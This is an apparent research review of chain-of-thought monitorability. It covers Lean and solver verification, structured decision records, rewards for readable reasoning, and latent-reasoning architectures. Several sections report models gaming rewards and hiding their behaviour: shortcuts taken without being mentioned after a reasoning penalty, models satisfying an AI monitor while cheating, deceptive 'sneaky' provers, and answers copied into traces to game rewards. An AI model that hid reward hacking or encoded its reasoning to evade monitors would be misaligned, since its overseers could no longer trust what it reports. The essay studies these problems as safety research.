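The mask helped slightly with short answers and more with free reasoning. Models did worse under full masking than under CRANE because they could not reason freely before answering. The experiment may understate the value of free reasoning, since it limited each response to 600 tokens, which is very short for several of these models. CRANE also achieves its result by leaving the reasoning in ordinary prose, so it guarantees the form of the formulas but does not constrain the argument that leads to them.

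### Handing the derivation to a solver

Another approach leaves the derivation to separate software. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Qing Lyu and colleagues had a model translate each question into a program, which ordinary software then ran to get the answer. In *Logic-LM* (2023), Liangming Pan and colleagues had a model write logical formulas. A solver worked out what followed from them and returned any error messages so the model could correct the formulas.

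For the pens problem, the model might write "boxes × pens_per_box − given_away" and set the three values to 3, 4 and 5. The software runs this program and returns 7. The derivation is faithful by construction because the program's output is the answer, so changing the 5 to a 6 changes the answer to 6.

The guarantee covers only what happens after the program is written. A model could translate trace (b) into a program that adds 3 and 4, and the software would faithfully calculate 7. A model that had seen the answer in a note could also write a program to produce that answer, and the program would contain no reference to the note.

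Sentences are easy to mistranslate into logic too. The premises "Only members may vote" and "Ann is a member" leave open whether Ann may vote, since there could be other requirements, such as a minimum age. The correct translation of the first is "if x may vote, x is a member". If a model reverses it to "if x is a member, x may vote", the solver will prove that Ann may vote, and every step of the proof will be valid.

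Banerjee and colleagues measured how often this part goes wrong. They gave models 203 reasoning problems written by experts, to translate into logic for a solver called Prover9. The counts for Llama-3.1-8B, calculated from their percentages, are:

| | Translations that compiled | Correct translations | Correct share of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no mask | 116 | 65 | 56% |
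| Grammar enforced throughout | 175 | 80 | 46% |
| CRANE | 174 | 94 | 54% |

Enforcing the grammar throughout produced 59 more translations that the solver could parse, but only 15 more correct ones. The extra translations may have come from harder problems. Even with CRANE, 80 translations compiled but were wrong, and a user who saw only that the solver had accepted the input would not have known which ones.

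Llama-3.1-8B is small and old, and a leading model would surely translate more accurately. But even with a better model, the solver can't compare the formulas with the English, so someone still has to do that.

### What a proof checker guarantees

In the formal mathematics of 2026, models write the derivation as well, and software only checks it. A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. A small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if it establishes that exact statement from the definitions and axioms. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, points out that other software can recheck an exported proof. This is a useful precaution because the kernel has had at least one bug that undermined its guarantee.

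Forcing reasoning into a formal language has a large benefit. Mathematicians can't check every result their work depends on, so they tend to rely on people and journals they trust. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), formal proofs let mathematicians build on a result wherever it was published. They can also build on a formally proved result from a model, whatever the model's reputation or reasoning style.

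OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows how far the guarantee extends. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. For about 38 of 290 results with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture.

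OpenAI's December papers on four-dimensional spheres have a similar gap. Lean verified a proof that one space has the topology of such a sphere but a different smooth structure, which disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the verified theorem doesn't cover this claim.

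Even a statement that looks right can mean the wrong thing. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would quickly find the mistake. A statement that is true but too easy to prove is more dangerous. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Lean would therefore accept a proof that a teacher's stock of pens never falls below zero, even if the teacher hands out five pens from a box of three.

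Reading the formal statement of an advanced theorem can be a research job in itself. The AI company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all, and it considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. That is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it still leaves readers trusting the definitions, although the method is meant to replace trust.

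With software, too, it matters exactly what has been proved. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system.

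This is much stronger than testing, which can only try some of those inputs, and the work exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. But an image library that returned a blank picture for every file could also satisfy a theorem about not crashing. To prove that a library works correctly, someone has to specify what it should do. The team avoided writing most of that specification by converting existing tests into formal statements.

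### Proofs that nobody reads

A formal proof may be valid and still useless as an explanation. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) says that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages, although it relied on earlier work that a formal version has to spell out. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at the code. Compiling it exhausted his computer's memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores.

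The proofs about software are longer still. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, which is more than 30 lines per instruction.

Legibility depends on more than length. Another set of slides on de Moura's website, also titled *Lean*, argues that formal mathematics is easier to read than an ordinary paper because a reader can click on any term to see its definition. This is plausible for a proof that a person has organised well. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

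People can also read only the statements and leave the proofs to Lean, which rejects incorrect ones. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a company's account of checking its own cryptography, says that a full protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The company found this much easier than checking the protocol paper's arguments by hand, especially with the Lean and English statements side by side.

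The chain of thought that produced a proof can be even less readable than the proof. Lean checks only the proof, not the model's chain of thought, which may contain dead ends, private shorthand or gibberish. Rewarding a model for proofs that Lean accepts is outcome-based reinforcement learning with an unusually reliable grader, and it does nothing to keep the chain of thought readable. Someone monitoring the model for sabotage still has to read the chain of thought, because a proof that a library never crashes wouldn't reveal what else the model considered while editing the code.

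### Records for decisions without proofs

Most decisions that people want an AI agent to justify have no proof. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a compromise in which the agent must file a structured record before doing anything with lasting effects, such as saving a memory or approving a plan. The record has fields for the claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence, the tests, what failed, what is missing and the verdict. The rules depend on the kind of claim. For example, evidence that two things occur together would not by itself support a claim that one causes the other.

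The main illustration is a flood rescue. A model predicts with high confidence that a plan will succeed, but its scores show that the situation is unlike the data the prediction is based on. The system therefore postpones the decision and requests a drone observation. After the observation, it adds a revision to the record without deleting the original entry, and approves a different route.

A requirement like this can be useful even if the agent reasons poorly. Software can easily check that a record exists and that the evidence field isn't empty, and investigators can later see what the agent relied on. Chang and Chang compare the record to an aircraft's flight recorder, which makes it possible to investigate a crash but doesn't fly the plane.

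Comparing TRACE to a flight recorder makes it seem more reliable than it is. A flight recorder gets its data from sensors connected to the aircraft, while a field labelled "evidence" contains whatever the system filling in the form put there. If that system is a language model, the record has the same weakness as a translation into logic, because an agent could decide for one reason and file a tidy record that gives another.

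Chang and Chang say that a TRACE score measures compliance with a stated policy and that no objective score for the quality of reasoning exists. Their flood example is invented, and they leave an experimental evaluation to future work. So there is no evidence yet that agents using these records make better decisions, or that auditors catch more mistakes.

### Where formalisation runs out

Many rules depend on words without precise definitions. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Lon Fuller asked in reply whether it would stop local patriots from mounting a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A programmer can define "vehicle" so that a solver settles every case, but the programmer then makes the difficult decisions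 when writing the definition, and the solver's proof gives no reason to accept the definition.

The loan applicant faces the same problem. A program can prove that 27,000 exceeds 25,000 more reliably than a chain of thought can. But whether her annual bonus counts towards the 27,000 depends on what the lender means by income. If a model settles that while translating her application into a formula, the most contestable step happens before the program checks anything.

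Formal treatment best suits steps whose meaning people already agree on, such as arithmetic, program behaviour and eligibility rules with defined terms. In a plan to enter a new market, a solver could check that the budget adds up and that no deadline comes before the work it depends on. The forecast of how many people will buy the product would still be a judgement, and a model could push the plan through by choosing a favourable number.

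## Can training keep reasoning readable without making it misleading?

Where formal rules run out, reasoning stays in prose, and a developer who wants readable prose has to train the model to write it. The usual approach adds a second term to the reward:

reward = reward for the answer + reward for the reasoning

That second term can measure how the text looks or whether a reader can use it. DeepSeek chose a very simple measure, a count of words.

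### Counting words in the right language

R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so DeepSeek changed two things when it trained R1. It began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of long traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included some of R1-Zero's own reasoning, which the developers had filtered and human annotators had corrected. Then, during reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) defines as a proportion:

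language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

A 400-word English trace with 20 Chinese words in it would earn 0.95.

To test the language-consistency reward, DeepSeek trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that language mixing grew steadily worse without the reward and stayed under control with it. Both versions had started from the same corrected traces, so good examples alone had not kept the language consistent. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. This was only one small model, so the effect on scores might be larger or smaller in a leading model.

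The reward depends only on which language the words are in, so it guarantees very little. "There are 3 + 4 = 7 pens" earns the full reward, and so do o3's "vantage" and "scoreboard", which are English words however o3 uses them. The advantage is that a model can't earn more by leaving out reasoning that looks bad.

### Penalising what the reasoning admits

Rewards that depend on the content of the reasoning are riskier. Suppose a model can solve a programming task honestly, which works 30% of the time, or write code that merely recognises the tests, which works 90% of the time. It gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests. The developer then subtracts 0.7 whenever its reasoning mentions the shortcut.

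| What the model does | Average reward before | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut and writes about it | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The developer hopes to move the model to honest solutions, but silent shortcuts receive three times as much reward. Whether training teaches the model to use silent shortcuts depends on whether it ever tries one and can carry it out without writing it down.

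Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

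If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them were silent. A 26% rise would bring the total to 126 at the end, with about 46 silent. Anyone who judged by the words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. This estimate is rough because the 26% refers to telltale features, not confirmed shortcuts. The traces still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so reading them remained worthwhile.

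In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Other developers have made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen its recent models' reasoning during some of their training. It adds that Anthropic had done this too, in about 8% of the training episodes for several Claude models. OpenAI presented evidence that its accident had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed. So grading the reasoning doesn't always do visible harm. The harm probably depends on how much a model could gain by changing what it wrote, which Google's penalty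 directly affected.

Grading only the answer can still make the reasoning misleading. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* points out that a model writes its answer after its reasoning, so harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely. Training that rewards harmless-looking answers therefore reinforces harmless-looking reasoning too.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

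A developer can also reward text for being useful to a reader. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with what they called a prover-verifier game. A small model, the verifier, reads a solution z to a problem x and estimates the probability V(x, z) that it is correct. A larger model, the prover, writes the solutions and plays one of two roles. In simplified form,

helpful prover's reward = V(x, z) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

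sneaky prover's reward = V(x, z) if the answer is wrong, and 0 if it is right

The verifier then trains on solutions from both roles, and the game repeats. Without the sneaky prover, the helpful one could raise its score by adopting any style the verifier happened to rate highly. The sneaky prover finds such weaknesses, and the next verifier learns to correct for them.

The experiment used school mathematics problems. Training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder to check. Over the rounds of the game, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate, though still less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. The team also had people judge solutions under time pressure. As the models' training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

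The provers' skills at writing for a small model and at misleading it both carried over to people. The two provers differed only in whether they were rewarded for right or wrong answers, so a developer needs to know the right answers during training. This is easy for school mathematics, but a developer may not know the right answer when the task is to plan entry into a new market. In that case, the same game could teach a model to be convincing without being right.

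### Traces that other models can continue

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, don't ask a reader for a verdict. In their method, REMUL, a "speaker" model writes a trace and gives an answer, a. Software cuts the trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three "listener" models then continue from each cut and reach answers of their own. If aᵢⱼ is listener i's answer from cut j,

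reward = Σᵢ Σⱼ [aᵢⱼ = a]

where the bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The speaker can earn from 0 to 9. It doesn't matter whether the answer is right, so a speaker that wrongly arrives at eight pens earns 9 if every listener follows it to eight.

On an easy question, every listener may reach the same answer whichever trace it reads. All the speaker's attempts then earn a reward of 9, and the training algorithm learns nothing from them because it works by comparing attempts. The reward affects training only on questions where some traces guide the listeners better than others.

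Training for matches alone made the speaker less accurate. When the team added a reward for correct answers, the two signals interfered and accuracy stalled, so they trained for correctness in a separate step. This step used supervised fine-tuning with the loss computed only on the tokens of the final answer, not on the reasoning. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of reasoning problems.

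| Trained for | Correct answers | Credits a hint that changed its answer | Dependence on its trace (0 to 1) | Legibility (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 93.2 |
| Correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 91.1 |
| Matches | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 94.7 |
| Matches, then correct answers (REMUL) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 94.1 |
| Crediting hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | not given |

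Dependence is higher when the model needs more of its trace before it can answer correctly. An AI grader scored legibility using Emmons and colleagues' prompt.

REMUL did slightly better than the untrained model in every column. The smallest of the four sets has 120 questions, so its two-point gain in accuracy there is only two or three questions. The hint figures are based on even fewer questions, since they count only those where the hint changed the answer. The consistency of the result is more persuasive than its size, because the models credited hints more often on all four sets, and so did a second speaker model from Microsoft's Phi-4 family.

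The last row is a warning about rewarding the model for crediting hints. With the reward, it credited them far more often, but it became less accurate and depended less on its own reasoning. It had learned to produce the sign used in one test of faithfulness without the dependence on its reasoning that should have come with it. Google's penalty had also changed what the model wrote without the matching change in behavior, since it removed mention of the conduct but not the conduct itself.

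A speaker could cheat in REMUL too, by stating its answer in the opening lines so that every listener copies it. The dependence scores suggest this didn't happen, since a model that had settled on its answer in the first lines could have answered early.

REMUL also changed the style of the reasoning. Phrases such as "wait" and "hold on" fell from about 4.2 to 3.8 per trace, and the traces became slightly shorter on three of the four sets. Sivakumaran and colleagues regard this as an improvement because the reasoning is easier to follow. However, Boppana and colleagues found that R1 wrote such phrases less often when it was confident throughout, so removing them might hide real doubt. Nobody has checked whether the hesitation REMUL removes is useful.

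### Traces that predict the output

Another approach rewards a trace for being informative about the output that follows it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measure this by mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. For prompts X, traces Z and outputs O they write it as I(O; Z | X), and they estimate it from 16 attempts at the same problem. For an attempt with trace z and output o,

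Î = ln P(o | z, x) − ln( (1/16) × Σₖ P(o | zₖ, x) )

The first term is large if the output was likely after its own trace. The second uses the output's average probability after all 16 traces in the group.

With four attempts the arithmetic is easy. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, and Î = ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.1. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the average is also 0.9 and Î is zero. A vague trace that could precede any output therefore earns nothing. The full reward, after an adjustment for the length of the output, is

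reward = task reward + min(a × Î, b)

where a sets the strength of the bonus and b caps it.

The team tested this on models with about seven billion parameters, in three tasks with deliberate loopholes:

- In a coding task, programs had to pass two visible tests, so a program could simply store the expected results.
- In a mathematics task, the grader accepted the right answer or any negative number.
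- In a translation task, the model had to turn a theorem from English into Lean, and the reward required only that the Lean code compile. A theorem that says "true is true" compiles.

In the mathematics and Lean tasks, models trained with the task reward alone learned to write what looked like honest work, with correct intermediate steps, and then use the loophole in the output. They did this even though the reward did not depend on the reasoning. The team then added a reward for reasoning that an AI monitor judged honest, which made the reasoning more misleading in all three tasks. In the coding task, the model cheated less at first, but after about 400 steps it learned to satisfy the monitor and went back to cheating.

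The table gives coverage scores from 0 to 4 at the end of training, again from an AI grader.

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor's approval and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was above 3.9 in all nine cases, so it didn't distinguish honest reasoning from misleading reasoning. Coverage wasn't reliable either. In mathematics, the traces that satisfied the monitor scored 3.27 for coverage and the ones trained for mutual information scored 3.33, even though the first model hid its use of the loophole behind plausible algebra and the second never used it.

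Mutual information did lead the coding model to unlearn its cheating and the Lean model to cheat less. A plausible reason is that a fake solution is a poor predictor of the number that follows it. If a trace works towards 12 but the model outputs −1, that output was no more likely after this trace than after any other.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds, more encouragingly, that ordinary outcome-based training can raise monitorability without any extra reward. The gains were negligible on excessively hard tasks and could shrink when training allowed longer traces, even if performance improved. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because Anwar and colleagues built loopholes into their tasks that created an incentive for the output to depart from the reasoning. But the more monitorable models in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* often attended less to their reasoning when writing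 the answer, so a monitor's success doesn't indicate that the answer depends more on the trace.

### What predictability leaves out

A trace can predict an output well and still leave out what a reader wants to know. Let Y be some property of the output, such as whether a program stores its test results. Anwar and colleagues prove a limit on how much an ideal reader's accuracy about Y can improve from seeing the trace as well as the prompt:

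improvement ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

If the trace carries no information about Y, reading it can't help. But the reward uses information about the whole output O, and only some of that information may concern Y. A trace that gives all the variable names in a program predicts much of the program's text but may reveal nothing about whether the program cheats.

A model could also raise its reward by copying the answer into the trace. The smaller models didn't, perhaps because they had no information about how the reward worked. So the team trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA science questions with prompts that explained the reward.

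| Prompt, with mutual-information reward | Correct answers | Traces with two or more copies of the answer | Traces that openly game the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.6% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Says that predictable answers earn reward | 91.3% | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Explains the formula and how to exploit it | 90.0% | 26.0% | 1.1% |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference to the reward. That is a fair reading of the last column, and copying doesn't always help, since an answer that is likely after every trace gets no reward. However, a hint about the reward increased copying 14-fold, and a model that works out how its training operates might do the same without the hint.

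The mutual-information reward may reduce accuracy. With the ordinary prompt and only the task reward, the model answered 91.4% of questions correctly, almost ten points more than with the mutual-information reward. The gap disappeared with the other two prompts, so it may have been an unlucky run, but these figures don't show that the method leaves accuracy intact.

### Does it help a person?

The rewards for being understood use different readers. The prover-verifier game uses a weaker model, REMUL uses three models of about the speaker's size, and the mutual-information reward uses the trained model's own probabilities. The choice of reader matters because a model may be able to use text that nobody else can.

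In the pens problem, a model might come to write "vorl" in place of "multiply, then take away what was given". The word would change the probability of the model's answer, so the mutual-information reward could be high even though a person would learn nothing from it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that such private codes are possible in theory, but say the codes didn't generally appear in their experiments.

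A speaker has a harder time keeping a private code when its listeners aren't copies of itself. When Sivakumaran and colleagues made all three listeners copies of the speaker, accuracy hardly changed, but the gain in crediting hints fell from almost three points to less than one on the two sets they used. This may be because copies share the speaker's habits and can follow reasoning that other listeners couldn't, so they put little pressure on the speaker to be clear. Using a single listener, picked at random each time, didn't work either.

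But strong models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so they may all fill in the same missing step. A weaker reader avoids that problem, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it can lack the knowledge a hard subject needs.

Of these methods, only the prover-verifier game has been tested with human readers, and only on school mathematics. The legibility scores for REMUL and for mutual-information training came from AI graders, and one of those graders gave nearly full marks to reasoning that concealed cheating. How useful a text is can also differ sharply between people and models, as it did for R1's traces in Bhambri and colleagues' study.

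A better test would give people reasoning traces from before and after such training, with the last part removed. They would predict the answer and then mark the step that decided it. Marking the step is probably harder, since people scored near chance in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. Every reader could predict the right answer from a trace and still be mistaken about how the model reached it.

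### Can a user simply ask?

All these methods need control over training. Users can only ask for a form of reasoning in the prompt, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, suggests that this rarely works. The paper combined problems from existing tests with instructions about the form of the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords, or adding a given word to every sentence. Across more than 13,000 of these tasks, the traces of 13 reasoning models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time.

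The models usually understood the request. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. Larger models complied somewhat more, up to a point. Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Longer traces may score lower partly because they have more sentences in which a slip can occur, and one slip can spoil a whole trace. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of a slip, tripling a trace from 100 sentences to 300 cuts the chance of a perfect one from 37% to 5%. A reader who wanted orderly reasoning might be content with a trace in which 99% of the sentences had no slips. So the low scores don't mean the instructions had no effect.

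Not all reasoning models share this inability. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model older than the test, has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that Gemini models generally have more than OpenAI's.

Typing in lowercase also has little to do with logic. Someone who wanted valid reasoning would ask the model to number its steps or name the facts behind each one, but OpenAI's examples don't include this. Such a request might be easier to follow, since plenty of human writing has that form. But when the team searched automatically for prompts that improved compliance, the improvement carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words, so a user can't assume that wording that works for one rule will work for another.

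Developers could presumably train models to follow these requests. OpenAI would rather models stayed bad at this, because a model that can't restyle its reasoning on demand is also less able to arrange it to impress a reader. If a model could produce numbered premises on request, they would be weaker evidence that it had reasoned from them. A user can still ask for numbered steps in the final answer, but the model writes that answer after most of the reasoning is done, and the steps may be as tidy and selective as any other summary.

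## What can still be read when a model reasons outside text?

Rewarding clear reasoning can improve only the reasoning a model writes down. How much it has to write depends partly on its architecture, because one pass through the network can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row. Some designs allow much longer runs of steps between words, and in September 2026 OpenAI released a model that reportedly uses one of these designs.

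### Counting the steps between words

Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer can do one step that depends on the step before it. A task with 1,000 dependent steps then takes at least ten passes through the network. The model has to carry its progress from one pass to the next in text, so it writes at least nine tokens along the way. If it runs its layers twice for each token, it needs to write only four.

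The example supports the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues, but it also shows that the architecture required only nine tokens of text, which leaves little to read. Models write far more than the minimum because of how they learned to reason.

A "layer" is also a poor unit, since one design may do much more in a layer than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore break the whole computation into elementary operations on one or two numbers and count the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because two additions can happen at the same time and a third combines their results. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

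- The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a simple function to the result, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. The same function can be computed in different ways, so its depth is the smallest total that any arrangement of operations allows:

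depth = minimum over all circuits of (longest path through the circuit)

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculation steps between two points that people can interpret, such as one written token and the next. The definition limits the size of the circuit, because otherwise a huge table of stored answers could replace a long calculation.

Nobody knows how to find the minimum number of steps a large network needs, but any circuit that performs the same computation gives an upper limit. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these limits range from 4,490 steps for the version with one billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Longer texts raise the limit only slightly. The formula for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 × log₂(number of tokens), so doubling the length of the text adds eight steps.

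The team also wrote software that takes only seconds to estimate the limit, though its estimates are about 28% higher than careful calculation by hand. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, a design in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token, and 11,268 for a Gemma model with a similar number of active parameters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that mixtures of experts are shallower. But their mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and the Gemma model had 48, which explains much of the difference.

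These limits describe how long a silent chain of steps could be. A better-trained network can do more with the same depth.

### Feeding back a vector, or running the layers again

In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta proposed Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a design that lets a model reason without generating a token after each pass. A special marker switches the model into a silent mode, in which the final vector from each pass is used directly as the next input. Another marker returns the model to writing.

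Training started from examples with written reasoning and proceeded in stages. The first stage replaced the first written step with vectors, the second replaced the first two steps, and so on. The training loss covered only the remaining text, so nothing specified what the vectors should contain.

GPT-2, an old and small model, solved 34% of a set of school mathematics problems with Coconut, 43% with written reasoning and 17% with no reasoning. On a logic puzzle where it helps to look several moves ahead, it scored 97% with Coconut and 78% with written reasoning. However, a rival method that gradually removed the written steps without replacing them with vectors did about as well on the puzzle, so the vectors may not be why Coconut beat written reasoning there.

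A looped, or recurrent-depth, model still writes tokens but runs some of its layers repeatedly. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built such a model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the output. Each repetition starts from the result of the previous one and receives the processed input again. With 32 repetitions, the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, using only eight distinct ones, before it writes an ordinary token.

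Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula that makes it easy to compare these designs. For an ordinary Transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens,

depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Take a model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens. Each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86.

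| Design | Depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 8,600 |
| The same with vectors twice as long | 9,000 |
| Layers run twice for each token | 17,200 |
| 50 vectors fed back in place of words | 430,000 |

(Sheffield and colleagues allow more complicated elementary operations than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, so these figures aren't comparable with those for Gemma.)

Developers can make an ordinary Transformer much larger without adding much depth. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the depth of open models has grown slowly for years, and no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. Looping can add as much depth at once as years of ordinary growth, but depth is still limited because the model writes a token after each set of loops. With Coconut, depth keeps growing as long as the silent mode lasts.

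A model that writes ordinary-looking text may still be computationally deep. In a "full-bandwidth" Transformer, a design from 2026, the network writes tokens and also passes vectors forward from one position to the next, so a long calculation could run alongside the normal prose a reader sees. Memory can have the same effect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if a model stores vectors from one task, works on them further in the next and stores the result, the size of the network no longer limits the depth of its computation.

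### Decoding the hidden steps

Hidden vectors might still be readable with the right tools. The simplest, the logit lens, takes a vector from inside the network and applies the network's last stage, which normally turns a vector into probabilities for words. Hao and colleagues used a similar method on a problem about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. His weekly total is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. The first hidden vector decoded to "180" and "9", which are 3 × 60 and 3 × 3. Either is a sensible first step, and the vector apparently held both, whereas written reasoning would have had to start with one.

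The method worked much less well on Geiping's looped model. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Wenquan Lu and colleagues gave the model arithmetic problems and looked for intermediate results as it looped. They found little sign of an orderly sequence of steps, and what they could decode depended heavily on the layer and the version of the lens. The steps may have been present in a form the lens can't decode. The extra loops also helped the model only slightly on these problems, so there may have been little hidden reasoning to find.

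A milder design called Soft Thinking gives the model a blend of the vectors for several likely words instead of the vector for one. Junhong Wu and colleagues reported in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) that models mostly continued as if they had received only the likeliest word. Recording that word at each step would therefore give a fairly good record of the reasoning, but the blend would then offer little advantage over ordinary text. This difficulty is probably general, because a hidden step that translates neatly into a word could have been written as that word. The designs with the most to gain are those whose vectors hold things that words don't.

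Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether Coconut's vectors might count as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues don't count them, since they call a point in the computation readable only if the model first learned to produce material there that humans can understand, its outputs there have not expanded beyond that material, and developers haven't changed what those outputs stand for. They also exclude text that developers have heavily trained to encode activations, because it could become a code that only looks like English.

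Under this standard, the tokens in a chain of thought count as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning garbles them, so "vantage" and "scoreboard" count too. Sheffield and colleagues defined it this way so that a developer can calculate a model's depth before training it. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but people may still be unable to understand them.

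### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth. The report relied on an anonymous source who knew about the model's development, according to Hashim. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with an expletive. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if true this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

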